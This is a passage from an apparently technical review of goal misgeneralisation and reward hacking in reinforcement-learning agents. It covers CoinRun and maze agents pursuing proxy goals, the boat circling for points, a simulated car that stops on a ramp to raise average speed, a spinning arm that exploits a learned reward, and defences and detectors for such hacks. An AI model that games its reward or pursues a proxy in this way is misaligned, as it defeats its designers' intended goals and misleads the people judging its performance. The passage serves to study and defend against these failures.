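In 2026, Brown and Young found the opposite preference. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. Shape guided the agents' choices more than colour did. Several differences could explain the contrast with Maze II. Each object filled a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so its shape was easy to make out. Red and blue each occupied a single grid, without the ambiguity of yellow. Brown and Young also used a different kind of network, to which they attribute the preference for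 shape. They trained only one seed for each combination of goals. This is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, although the large number of combinations partly makes up for it.

Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then on another. The agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the old goal, even when the new goal did not share them. If the two goals did share a feature, such as the cross shape, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new colour much less than they would have without a shared feature.

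The researchers reproduced most of this with a simple model. It gives each object a value v, the sum of the values of its features, and says that an agent alone with that object will go to it with probability

e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on an object raises the values of its features until v is high enough. If "cross" already has a high value from earlier training, v has little left to rise, so the new colour gains little. The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. With a single set of 57 fitted numbers, the model predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives the researchers tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A designer who knew which features a type of network picks up fastest could use such a model to guess the likely proxy before testing for it.

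### Useless keys

Keys and Chests resembles the keys task in the minimax-regret experiments. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to earn a reward. Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio for the test, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which lowered its discounted return by delaying a reward it could have had immediately.

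Unlike in the coin and cheese cases, the proxy here never matched the intended goal perfectly. An agent that only collected keys would have scored nothing in training, so the learned behaviour must have included opening chests. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". The error usually only delayed the agent, which makes this a milder failure than running past the coin.

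Occasionally the agent did worse because it received the game as images. The top right corner of each image shows the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these drawings, leaving the remaining chests closed. An agent given a list of object positions could not have made this mistake unless the list included the drawings.

### Two proxies in one network

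PPO trains two outputs together. One, the actor, chooses the next action. The other, the critic, looks at the same image and estimates how much reward is still to come. During training the algorithm uses the critic's estimate V to judge each action. In its simplest form, the judgement is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the situation before the action, s′ the situation after it, r the reward received in between and γ the discount factor. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than the critic had estimated, and the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it again.

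Langosco and colleagues examined both outputs of the CoinRun agent. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the estimate. Changes to the wall at the end of the level had at least as much effect as changes to the coin.

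If the actor had the same goal as the critic, it would stop at the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time walked through it and kept going right, while the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. This rules out "go to the wall" as a description of the actor's goal and leaves "go right".

One network can contain two proxies because the actor and the critic share the layers that process the image but have separate final layers, trained on different errors. The wall is an excellent cue for estimating future reward, because a wall in view means that the coin is a few steps away. It is much less useful for choosing an action, since moving right is nearly always correct, whether or not the wall is in view. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, just in front of the wall, so the network never received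 an image from beyond the wall, where the two outputs would have conflicted. After training, the program takes its actions from the actor alone, and nothing corrects the mismatch between the actor and the critic.

This explanation is an inference from how the algorithm works. Langosco's team conclude only that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. They add that an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the correct values. A designer therefore cannot check an agent's goal by inspecting the critic, even though the critic's output is a single number that is easy to plot.

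### Inside the networks

Jacob Hilton and co-authors examined the internals of a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), before anyone had moved the coin. They traced the critic's estimates back to parts of the image and found that the coin appeared to raise them. One internal feature seemed to detect coins. This suggested that the network assigned value to the coin, but when researchers later ran the same network in altered levels, it ran past the coin like the other networks. In those levels, the coin generally stopped raising the estimate, and no single feature detected it regardless of its surroundings.

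Hilton's network had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the coin's position was not the only difference in the comparison. Still, the comparison shows a risk of examining a network's internals using only familiar levels. The coin and the wall always appeared together in those levels, so a feature that responded to the combination would have looked like a coin detector.

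In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one of Langosco's mouse networks in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The network had been trained with the cheese in the upper-right 5-by-5 region. They picked about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, and recorded which way the mouse went.

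The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. "Seeks the corner" is therefore a poor summary of its behaviour, since it pursued different goals in different mazes. The researchers could predict the outcome with 82% accuracy from three distances, such as the one from the corner to the cheese. The straight-line distance between mouse and cheese mattered even after they had allowed for the number of steps along the path. Cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away, yet it still attracted the mouse, which suggests that closeness in the image triggers the cheese-seeking behaviour.

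Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network follow the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. To test whether the mouse's behaviour depends on these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with those recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

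The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one number in one channel of the network to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though they could not send it everywhere. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking parts that they did not find.

These results help to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. A mouse that walks to the corner might be unable to detect cheese in unusual places. But this network represents the cheese's position internally, and that representation can direct the mouse's movements, including in mazes where the mouse goes elsewhere. This is good evidence that the mouse has the ability Shah and colleagues require before calling a failure goal misgeneralisation. No such test exists for most of the other agents in this section.

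### Failures without a moved target

In the Procgen experiments, the researchers caused the distribution shift by changing the levels. Shah and colleagues looked for shifts that arise in other ways, and in one of their gridworlds the agent causes the shift itself by destroying the monsters. The agent earns a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The team trained agents on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. Shields were worthless once the monsters were gone, but the agents kept collecting them instead of going for apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

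In another gridworld, the agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. Training never stopped, so there was no separate test. Once the agent became good at cutting, it usually felled every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut less. Shah's team read this as a wrong goal, "cut as fast as possible", which had worked while the agent was too unskilled to cut down all the trees. An equally possible reading is that the agent had not yet learned how trees grow back, which would be a failure of capability, and the long recovery makes this hard to dismiss.

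Their three-dimensional example, in which an agent follows a misleading partner from one coloured sphere to the next, is the most relevant to continuous control. A colleague who had worked on the agent noticed the behaviour and told Shah's team; nobody had designed it as a demonstration. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes how the agent observes and acts.

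The agent senses its surroundings through a simulated LIDAR, which sends out a 14-by-14 grid of rays, instead of a camera. Each ray returns the kind of object it hits and the distance, plus the colour if the object is a sphere. The agent's actions are five real numbers between −1 and 1, which control moving, turning, looking up or down, and jumping or crouching. The example therefore shows goal misgeneralisation with continuous actions, but not with image observations.

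Following the partner was a reliable way to score in training. Entering a correct sphere gives a point and entering a wrong one loses a point. With five spheres, a guessed order is right one time in twelve, whereas the partner in training always followed the correct order. The partner vanished at random during training episodes, so the agent also had to remember the route. An extra training signal rewarded the agent for accurately predicting the partner's position, but nothing directly rewarded it for following the partner.

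*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the same work, describes how this behaviour developed in a simpler version of the agent, in a small world without obstacles. The agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route after the partner had left. With more training, it began to try out orders for itself and no longer needed the partner, so in that world following was a stage on the way to the intended goal. The agent that Shah's team tested, in a larger world with obstacles, kept following its misleading partner. It is less clear whether that agent could have worked out the right order unaided, as the team's definition of goal misgeneralisation requires. According to Shah and colleagues, the agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to be selective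 about whom it follows.

### Buttons and chosen proxies

The experiments show that an agent can remain skilled after its environment changes but pursue an unintended goal. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause problems when they vary. In the Procgen experiments, the researchers also built a test to expose a particular proxy they had in mind. Brown and Young came closer to a survey by testing every pair of objects, though only for colour and shape.

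Nearly all of these agents also chose from a short list of actions. Procgen offers 15, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that only four of them do anything in the mazes. This may make some proxies unusually easy to learn. In CoinRun, an agent can follow the proxy "go right" mostly by repeating one action, with jumps where necessary, while the simulated arm has no equivalent action.

Discrete actions also make it easier to separate an agent's skill from its goal. A mouse that can walk to one corner of a maze already has every movement it needs to walk to another. The three-dimensional agent is similar despite its continuous actions, because the simulator turns "forward" into motion. With the arm, moving the target changes both the goal and the skill required.

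## Evidence from physics simulators: case reports, faulty rewards and shifted tasks

Most of the evidence about simulated bodies that do the wrong thing concerns faulty rewards, and much less concerns agents that learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. The earliest evidence consists of anecdotes in which someone trained a robot arm or evolved a virtual creature and saw it do something absurd. Writers often group these stories together, although some result from a bad scoring rule and others from a bug in the simulator.

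### The brick, the boat and the broken physics

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Ivaylo Popov and co-authors, 2017) describes an often-repeated case in which a robot arm, simulated in MuJoCo, had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and had 7.5 seconds for each attempt. When rewarded only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The agent received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick and 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 centimetres off the table, compared with 1 for a stack.

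While the researchers were designing these rewards, the agent learned to flip the brick over. Popov's team traced this to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping the brick presumably raised that point enough to count as a lift. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly different account, in which the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. In both accounts the reward was at fault, and the simulator calculated the flip correctly.

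In another failed version, the arm did not stack the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The team later avoided the need for reward shaping by starting episodes at random points along a successful attempt. A reward for the finished stack alone was then enough, so there were no intermediate rewards to exploit.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers assumed that the game's score would reflect finishing the race, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. The fault lay with the reward, because the agent scored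 high on the same reward that trained it. The case is therefore not goal misgeneralisation, although "hit targets" can look like a learned proxy for "finish the race".

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Digital evolution breeds programs instead of training them. It keeps the candidates that score highest on a fitness function, copies them with random changes, and repeats. The fitness function plays the same role as a reward.

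Several of these cases come from Karl Sims, who in the 1990s evolved creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator calculated motion by a simple method whose errors built up when things moved fast. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts quickly, gained energy from the errors and shot through the water. His jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. The scoring rules for swimming and jumping were reasonable, so the fault was in the simulator.

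A later simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back up, which gave the creatures free energy to vibrate across the floor. In a 1997 project to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, the software applied a force too large for the computer's memory to hold. The value overflowed to zero, so the software received a perfect score for gentleness.

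Sims also had a case in which the fault was in the score, not the physics. He measured walking by average speed over ten seconds, and the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Fixing such a score can create a new loophole. Another researcher, Krcah, evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the highest position of their centre of gravity, which favoured tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, kicked the foot of the pole upwards as they fell, and scored nearly ten times as high without jumping.

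Krakovna and colleagues argue that the difference between a bad reward and a bad simulator matters less than it seems. They cite a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that its designer made a wrong assumption about the physics, and that designers of real systems will make similar mistakes, for example about the security of traffic software. This is a fair point about the risk, but the two problems need different remedies. Patching the simulator would have stopped the walker from sliding, but it would not have fixed the boat's faulty reward.

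None of these cases shows a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. The closest is an experiment without a simulated body, in which networks had to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so the best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. The score was correct and the software had no bug, but alternating worked as well in training as learning what was edible. Randomising the order solved the problem. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, however, this would probably count as a capability failure, because the networks ignored most of their sensory input and never learned to tell food from poison.

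Case reports show that these failures happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the runs that went well and people mostly share the surprising ones. Details also change in the retelling, as they did in the brick example. Most of the reports don't include the true return, so readers can't compare it with the score. Case reports also can't show whether a more capable agent would exploit a faulty reward more or less, which would take a controlled experiment.

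### Nine faulty rewards and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran such an experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments, trained agents on each and measured both the true return and the proxy return. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. The table shows whether the true return fell as networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

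| Environment | Flaw in the reward | True return fell | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Cost to health too small | No | No |
| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
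| Riverraid (Atari game) | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk used instead of expected cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards led to misalignment, and in four of these the change was sudden. Beyond a certain network size, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour, and the proxy return jumps while the true return drops. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and it makes the misalignment hard to predict from results with smaller networks.

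Their clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a ramp. The agent sets the acceleration, a real number, of some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged.

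Stopping scores better because the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows every car to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If the car on the ramp stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. The proxy return goes up, although one car never arrives and the average commuting time rises steeply.

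In the traffic environment, the researchers also varied how finely the agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number. With finer control, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true return fell. This is one of the few results that bear directly on continuous actions, and it suggests that an agent limited to a short list of actions may exploit a faulty reward less. However, the researchers tested this in only one environment, with one network size.

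Designers also cannot rely on a positive correlation between proxy return and true return to rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes, for agents at the start of training and for fully trained ones. In most cases it was clearly positive, and reward hacking occurred anyway. The correlation was also higher early in training, when a designer would be most likely to check it. Only the merging task with average speed as its proxy reward had a negative correlation.

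The blood glucose task is the other one with continuous actions. Every five minutes, the agent observes four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, then chooses the next dose. The reward is based on a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers took the true goal to be low expected cost, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

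Whether this is misalignment depends on whose goal counts. Pan and colleagues have in mind a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment, but a doctor concerned only with health would prefer the larger networks. In the similar COVID case, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because imposing restrictions before the public sees signs of infection may be politically damaging. The car stuck on the ramp is stronger evidence of misalignment, since few people would defend that behaviour under any reading of the goal.

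### Riverraid, the one task with images

Riverraid is the only one of the four environments in which the agent sees images. The agent flies a plane over a river and chooses from 18 discrete actions. The table's "no" for both Riverraid rewards means only that larger networks did not lower the true return.

For one of the rewards, the intended goal was to stay alive as long as possible while moving smoothly, but the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. The proxy and true returns rose together at first, but with more training the true return fell while the proxy return kept rising.

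The other reward encouraged what Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive and shoots as little as possible. The true return was the game's own score. Both returns improved with larger networks, which flew better and survived longer. Although players score by destroying enemies, the plane also earns points by passing checkpoints, so surviving longer raised the score too.

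Some agents trained on the pacifist reward found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator keeps running. The stationary plane had nothing to crash into and did not need to shoot, so its proxy return was high. Pan and colleagues mention the bug only briefly and do not connect it with network size.

Riverraid therefore does not show that agents that learn from images are safe from reward hacking. It also provides little evidence about whether images make hacking more or less likely, because the game differs from the other environments in its actions, learning algorithm and type of reward flaw.

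### Detecting and repairing a faulty reward

Because the transitions were sudden, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a misaligned policy without access to the true reward. They gave the program a trusted policy, usually a small network that behaved acceptably. The program compared this policy's choices with those of an unknown policy in the same situations and treated a large difference as a warning.

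Each detector's score was the chance that it would give a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector, which averaged the differences over an episode, reached 89% on a traffic bottleneck but only 53% on the merging task when the reward measured average speed, and 45% on the COVID task. Another, which used the range of the differences, reached 88% on the COVID task but 57% on the merging task when the reward measured speed only near the merge. Every detector scored below 60% in at least one test. Each test set had only 10 to 23 policies.

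Later researchers have used the same environments to test repairs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the faulty reward and learn a correction to add to it. They compare episodes from the agent with episodes from a safe but mediocre policy and record which is better. When the faulty reward ranks a pair wrongly, their method favours lowering the worse episode's reward over changing the better one's. They reason that most known reward hacks come from reward functions that give too much reward in some situations. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the comparisons came from a statistical model of a human judge instead of real people.

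### Planted hacks in Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah

The traffic and glucose tasks have real-valued actions but no simulated bodies. Opryshko and colleagues studied reward hacking in three standard MuJoCo tasks by adding a loophole to each. Because the loopholes are planted, researchers can record exactly when an agent uses one. Besides the button in Reacher, they added loopholes to Ant, which has a four-legged body, and HalfCheetah, which has a two-dimensional body with two legs. Both tasks normally reward the agent mainly for running forward.

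| Task | Condition for the bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Hand stays in a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps | 50, once |
| Ant | Total contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Front tip lower than −0.23 and forward speed above 6 | 1 for each millimetre the tip is below zero |

The Ant and HalfCheetah bonuses imitate sensor faults. On a real legged robot, hard footfalls can overload the accelerometer and inflate the speed reading. A downward-facing optical sensor can also overestimate speed when it gets too close to the ground. The true return in each task is the normal reward without the bonus.

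An ant that meets the bonus condition gains at least 4,000 points in a single step, and a cheetah at least 230, while ordinary running at those speeds earns only a few points per step. An agent that finds the bonus by chance therefore has a strong incentive to repeat it. The size of the bonus also makes the hack easy to detect from the reward alone, which matters when judging the defence.

The ordinary agents used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and learned to hack the reward. The Ant result is less clear than the other two. The agent's true return was lower than that of the oracle agent, which trained on the true reward, but Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing high contact forces is too unreliable for the agent to settle on a stable way of moving. Part of the lost return may therefore have arisen because the faulty reward kept the agent from learning to run, not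 because the agent exploited the loophole skilfully.

### A defence that tries out each lesson first

The defence, called Modification-Considering Value Learning, controls which experiences the agent may learn from. Each experience is a single step, made up of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The method needs initial data without hacking, so the agent first moves at random, which is very unlikely to trigger a bonus. It does this for 30,000 steps in Reacher, or 100,000 in the other two tasks. A network called the reward model learns from these steps to predict the reward for any situation and action.

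During the main training, the program compares each new reward with the model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience in the memory from which the agent learns. If they differ by more than a threshold, it makes two copies of the agent. One copy trains for 10,000 updates on the existing memory, while the other trains for 10,000 updates with the new experience added to every batch. The program then lets both copies act from the same starting positions and gives each attempt the score

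R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ̂(sₙ, aₙ)

where R̂ is the predicted reward, γ the discount factor and Q̂ the agent's own estimate of the return still to come after n steps. If the copy that trained on the new experience scores at least as high on average, the program admits the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

Suppose that the arm has just received a bonus of 50 for holding the button. The copy that trains on this experience learns to go to the button, wherever the target is. The reward model was trained without the bonus and scores the copy by its distance from the target. The copy gets a low score, so the program rejects the experience. If the arm instead finds a quicker way to the target, the copy that trains on that experience scores higher and the program accepts it.

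The long trial period is essential. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking in a gridworld test by Opryshko and colleagues. One update barely changes the behaviour. By the time many small updates have changed it, the agent's estimates already include the bonus, so the hack looks like an improvement.

The researchers also prove that if every score is within ε of the true return, the defence rejects any experience that would make the trained copy's true return more than 2ε lower than the other copy's. At worst, the score is ε too high for the trained copy and ε too low for the other, so if the true returns differ by more than 2ε, the trained copy still gets the lower score. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the reward model and the value estimate, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

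Over 10 seeds, agents with the defence reached a true return comparable to the oracle's in all three MuJoCo tasks, although the HalfCheetah average was slightly lower, within the margin of error. An agent that stopped learning after the initial data did much worse, so the defence did not succeed merely by blocking all learning. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual in Reacher, 3 times as long in Ant and 4.2 times as long in HalfCheetah.

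A much simpler method also matched the oracle in Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. The researchers froze the reward model after the random movements and trained the agent on the model's predictions, ignoring the rewards from the environment. They made no copies and rejected nothing. This probably worked because the model was trained before the agent found the bonus, so its predictions could not include it, and because data from random movement was enough to learn the rest of the reward.

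The simple method was somewhat less reliable. Three of its ten HalfCheetah seeds ended below the worst oracle seed, compared with one under the full defence, and in Ant the numbers were three and two. In one Ant seed, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until the predicted return was far above anything possible and the true return collapsed. This was a hack of a learned reward rather than a planted one. The full defence had a clear advantage in a gridworld where the frozen model misjudged a penalty, but the three MuJoCo tasks provide little evidence that the copies and comparisons are necessary.

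The defence also depends on the hack being rare at first. Opryshko and colleagues say that it would not stop the CoastRunners boat if the reward model had already learned to reward hitting the targets. In the MuJoCo tasks, the defence scored the copies by running them in the true simulator. Doing the same for a physical robot would mean letting the suspect copy control it, or relying on a learned model of the robot's movements, which the researchers tested only in a gridworld.

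In all three tasks, the agent encounters the loophole during training, and the task does not change afterwards. The experiments are therefore about reward hacking. They do not show what an agent trained on a correct reward would do in a new situation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tests another defence on two more MuJoCo bodies, Hopper and Walker2d, but defines the intended behaviour less directly. For Walker2d, it uses a return of 110 as the reference for stable walking. A policy trained separately with a penalty on jerky joint movements averaged 108.3 over 20 seeds, which supports that figure. But two very different gaits can earn the same return, and a walker that legitimately improved would move away from the reference. A planted bonus is more direct because researchers can subtract it to find exactly how much of the return came from the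 hack.

### Correct rewards and shifted tasks

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to demonstrating goal misgeneralisation in a simulated body. The researchers built eight tasks in which two features of the situation always occurred together during training, although neither caused the other, and then broke that link for the test. Four of the tasks use Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that runs on MuJoCo, and four use a driving simulator. The agents observed lists of numbers, not images.

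In the Door task, for instance, the position of the handle was linked to the position of the door, so an agent could learn to infer one from the other. The table gives the average reward in the four arm tasks after the link was broken, on a scale where an ordinary agent scores 1 in its training conditions. The ordinary agent used SAC, another standard algorithm for continuous control.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Trained with random noise | Trained with swapped features |
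|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The last column shows Ding and colleagues' proposed remedy. During training, their program takes a recorded situation and replaces one feature with its value from another record, chosen to differ strongly in that feature but little in the others. A learned model then predicts what would happen next and the reward. The agent therefore trains on situations in which the features are no longer correlated. Adding random noise to the training situations, a common way to make agents more robust, barely helped in Stack and worsened results in the other three tasks.

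This pattern suggests that the ordinary agents had learned to rely on the link between the features. If they had merely been fragile, training with noise should have helped more. In another experiment that supports this, the researchers encouraged the network to use fewer of its inputs. This helped when one of the linked features was irrelevant to the task, but not when both were relevant, as with the door and its handle, because the agent cannot then solve the problem by ignoring one.

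An agent can rely on a misleading feature without having learned a wrong goal. Ding and colleagues' results show that the agents did badly in the new situation, but not whether they kept their skills. A Door score of 0.08 could come from an arm that reaches smoothly to where the handle used to be relative to the door, or from one that jams against the frame. Only the first would be a good candidate for goal misgeneralisation. Measuring a proxy return, such as closeness to the handle's expected position, would help to distinguish the two.

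Langosco and colleagues note that earlier research on robustness largely failed to distinguish agents that pursue the wrong goal under new conditions from agents that lose their skills. Robustness researchers usually want to raise the agent's score, so the cause of a low score may not matter much to them.

Other studies contain parts of the missing experiment. *MapGo* (2021) presents a learning method for tasks with targets and trains simulated ants to walk to a position. In one version the target lies around a fixed, distant area, and in the other it can be anywhere, which is almost the same contrast as between the left-trained arm and an arm with random targets. However, the paper compares how fast the ants learn. With targets anywhere, ants trained with MapGo succeeded 95% of the time after about 200,000 steps, compared with about 40% for the best rival method. A test for goal misgeneralisation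 would involve moving the target behind the ants trained on the fixed area and seeing where they walked.

Some agents have also coped well with a change of goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on a large variety of goals in simulated three-dimensional worlds. During training, the agents received their current goal as an input, and it stayed the same throughout each episode. The researchers then switched the goal partway through an episode in 500 test tasks. The agents scored almost exactly as well as agents whose memory the researchers had reset at the switch. This fits the theory, since training on many goals had given the agents a reason to attend to the goal they received. The result provides little evidence about an agent whose goal never varied in training.

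A brief search found no study that trained a MuJoCo arm, ant or walker on a correct reward with a fixed target, then moved the target and showed which goal the agent pursued. Experiments with two-legged walkers in research on regret-based training do not provide such evidence, because they change the terrain but not the goal. The standard tasks may partly explain the lack of studies. Reacher already places its target at random, while Ant and HalfCheetah have no target and reward forward movement, so a researcher has to alter these tasks before there is an obvious proxy to test.

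The best direct demonstration of goal misgeneralisation with continuous actions is still Shah and colleagues' agent that followed a misleading partner, but that agent had no joints to coordinate. It is still unknown whether an agent that must move its body by applying torques to its joints would pursue an old target as skilfully.

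## Experiments with rewards learned from human preferences or from images

In the MuJoCo tasks described so far, the reward was a hand-written formula, but some goals are hard to express that way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged body that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Making these judgements took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

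Researchers use the human judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. The agent then learns from these predictions as it would from any other reward. Using a reward model adds a new way to fail, because the model may learn a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour in the clips people compared.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Researchers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the predicted returns of two attempts into the probability that a person will prefer one of them:

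P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the model predicts for each attempt, summed over all its steps. Suppose the simulated arm stops short of its target in attempt A and reaches it in attempt B, and the model currently predicts r(A) = −6 and r(B) = −4. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers B is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Training changes the model only slightly if the person chooses B, but much more if the person chooses A, which had a predicted probability of 0.12. Over the whole set of comparisons, training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

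The comparisons cover a limited set of attempts, but the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model overrates a behaviour that nobody compared, the agent tends to find it. Optimising the reward therefore causes a distribution shift even if the task stays the same, whereas in the Procgen experiments researchers had to move the coin or the cheese. Testing the reward model on new comparisons does not reveal the problem if they come from the same kind of attempts as the old ones.

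### Accurate rewards and a spinning arm

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards learned from preferences in Reacher and two simulated care tasks. In one care task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the other it scratches an itch on the patient's arm. The researchers produced attempts of varying quality by mixing random actions into a skilled agent's behaviour. Comparing every pair of 324 attempts gave 52,326 comparisons. The researchers used the true reward to label which attempt in each pair was better, so the comparisons contained no human error.

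They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The success rates are averages over three seeds.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

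In Reacher, the agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but gave a high score to a folded arm that was spinning. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the model had given speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at the speeds in the comparisons, but the spinning arm moved so much faster that the small weight produced a large reward.

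The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In most of the compared attempts, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The correct reward for position is −|d|, but the reward model had learned something close to −d, which gives the same values as long as the spoon stays in front. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20, but −d gives +20, which is higher than the reward of 0 for reaching the mouth.

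A low success rate could also mean that reinforcement learning had failed to optimise the learned reward. To check this, Tien and colleagues scored both sets of agents with the learned reward. In Reacher, the spinning arm scored 45.0 under the learned reward and −42.7 under the true reward, while the arm trained on the true reward scored 3.4 and −5.6. The worse agent also scored higher under the learned reward in the other two tasks, so training had successfully optimised a wrong reward.

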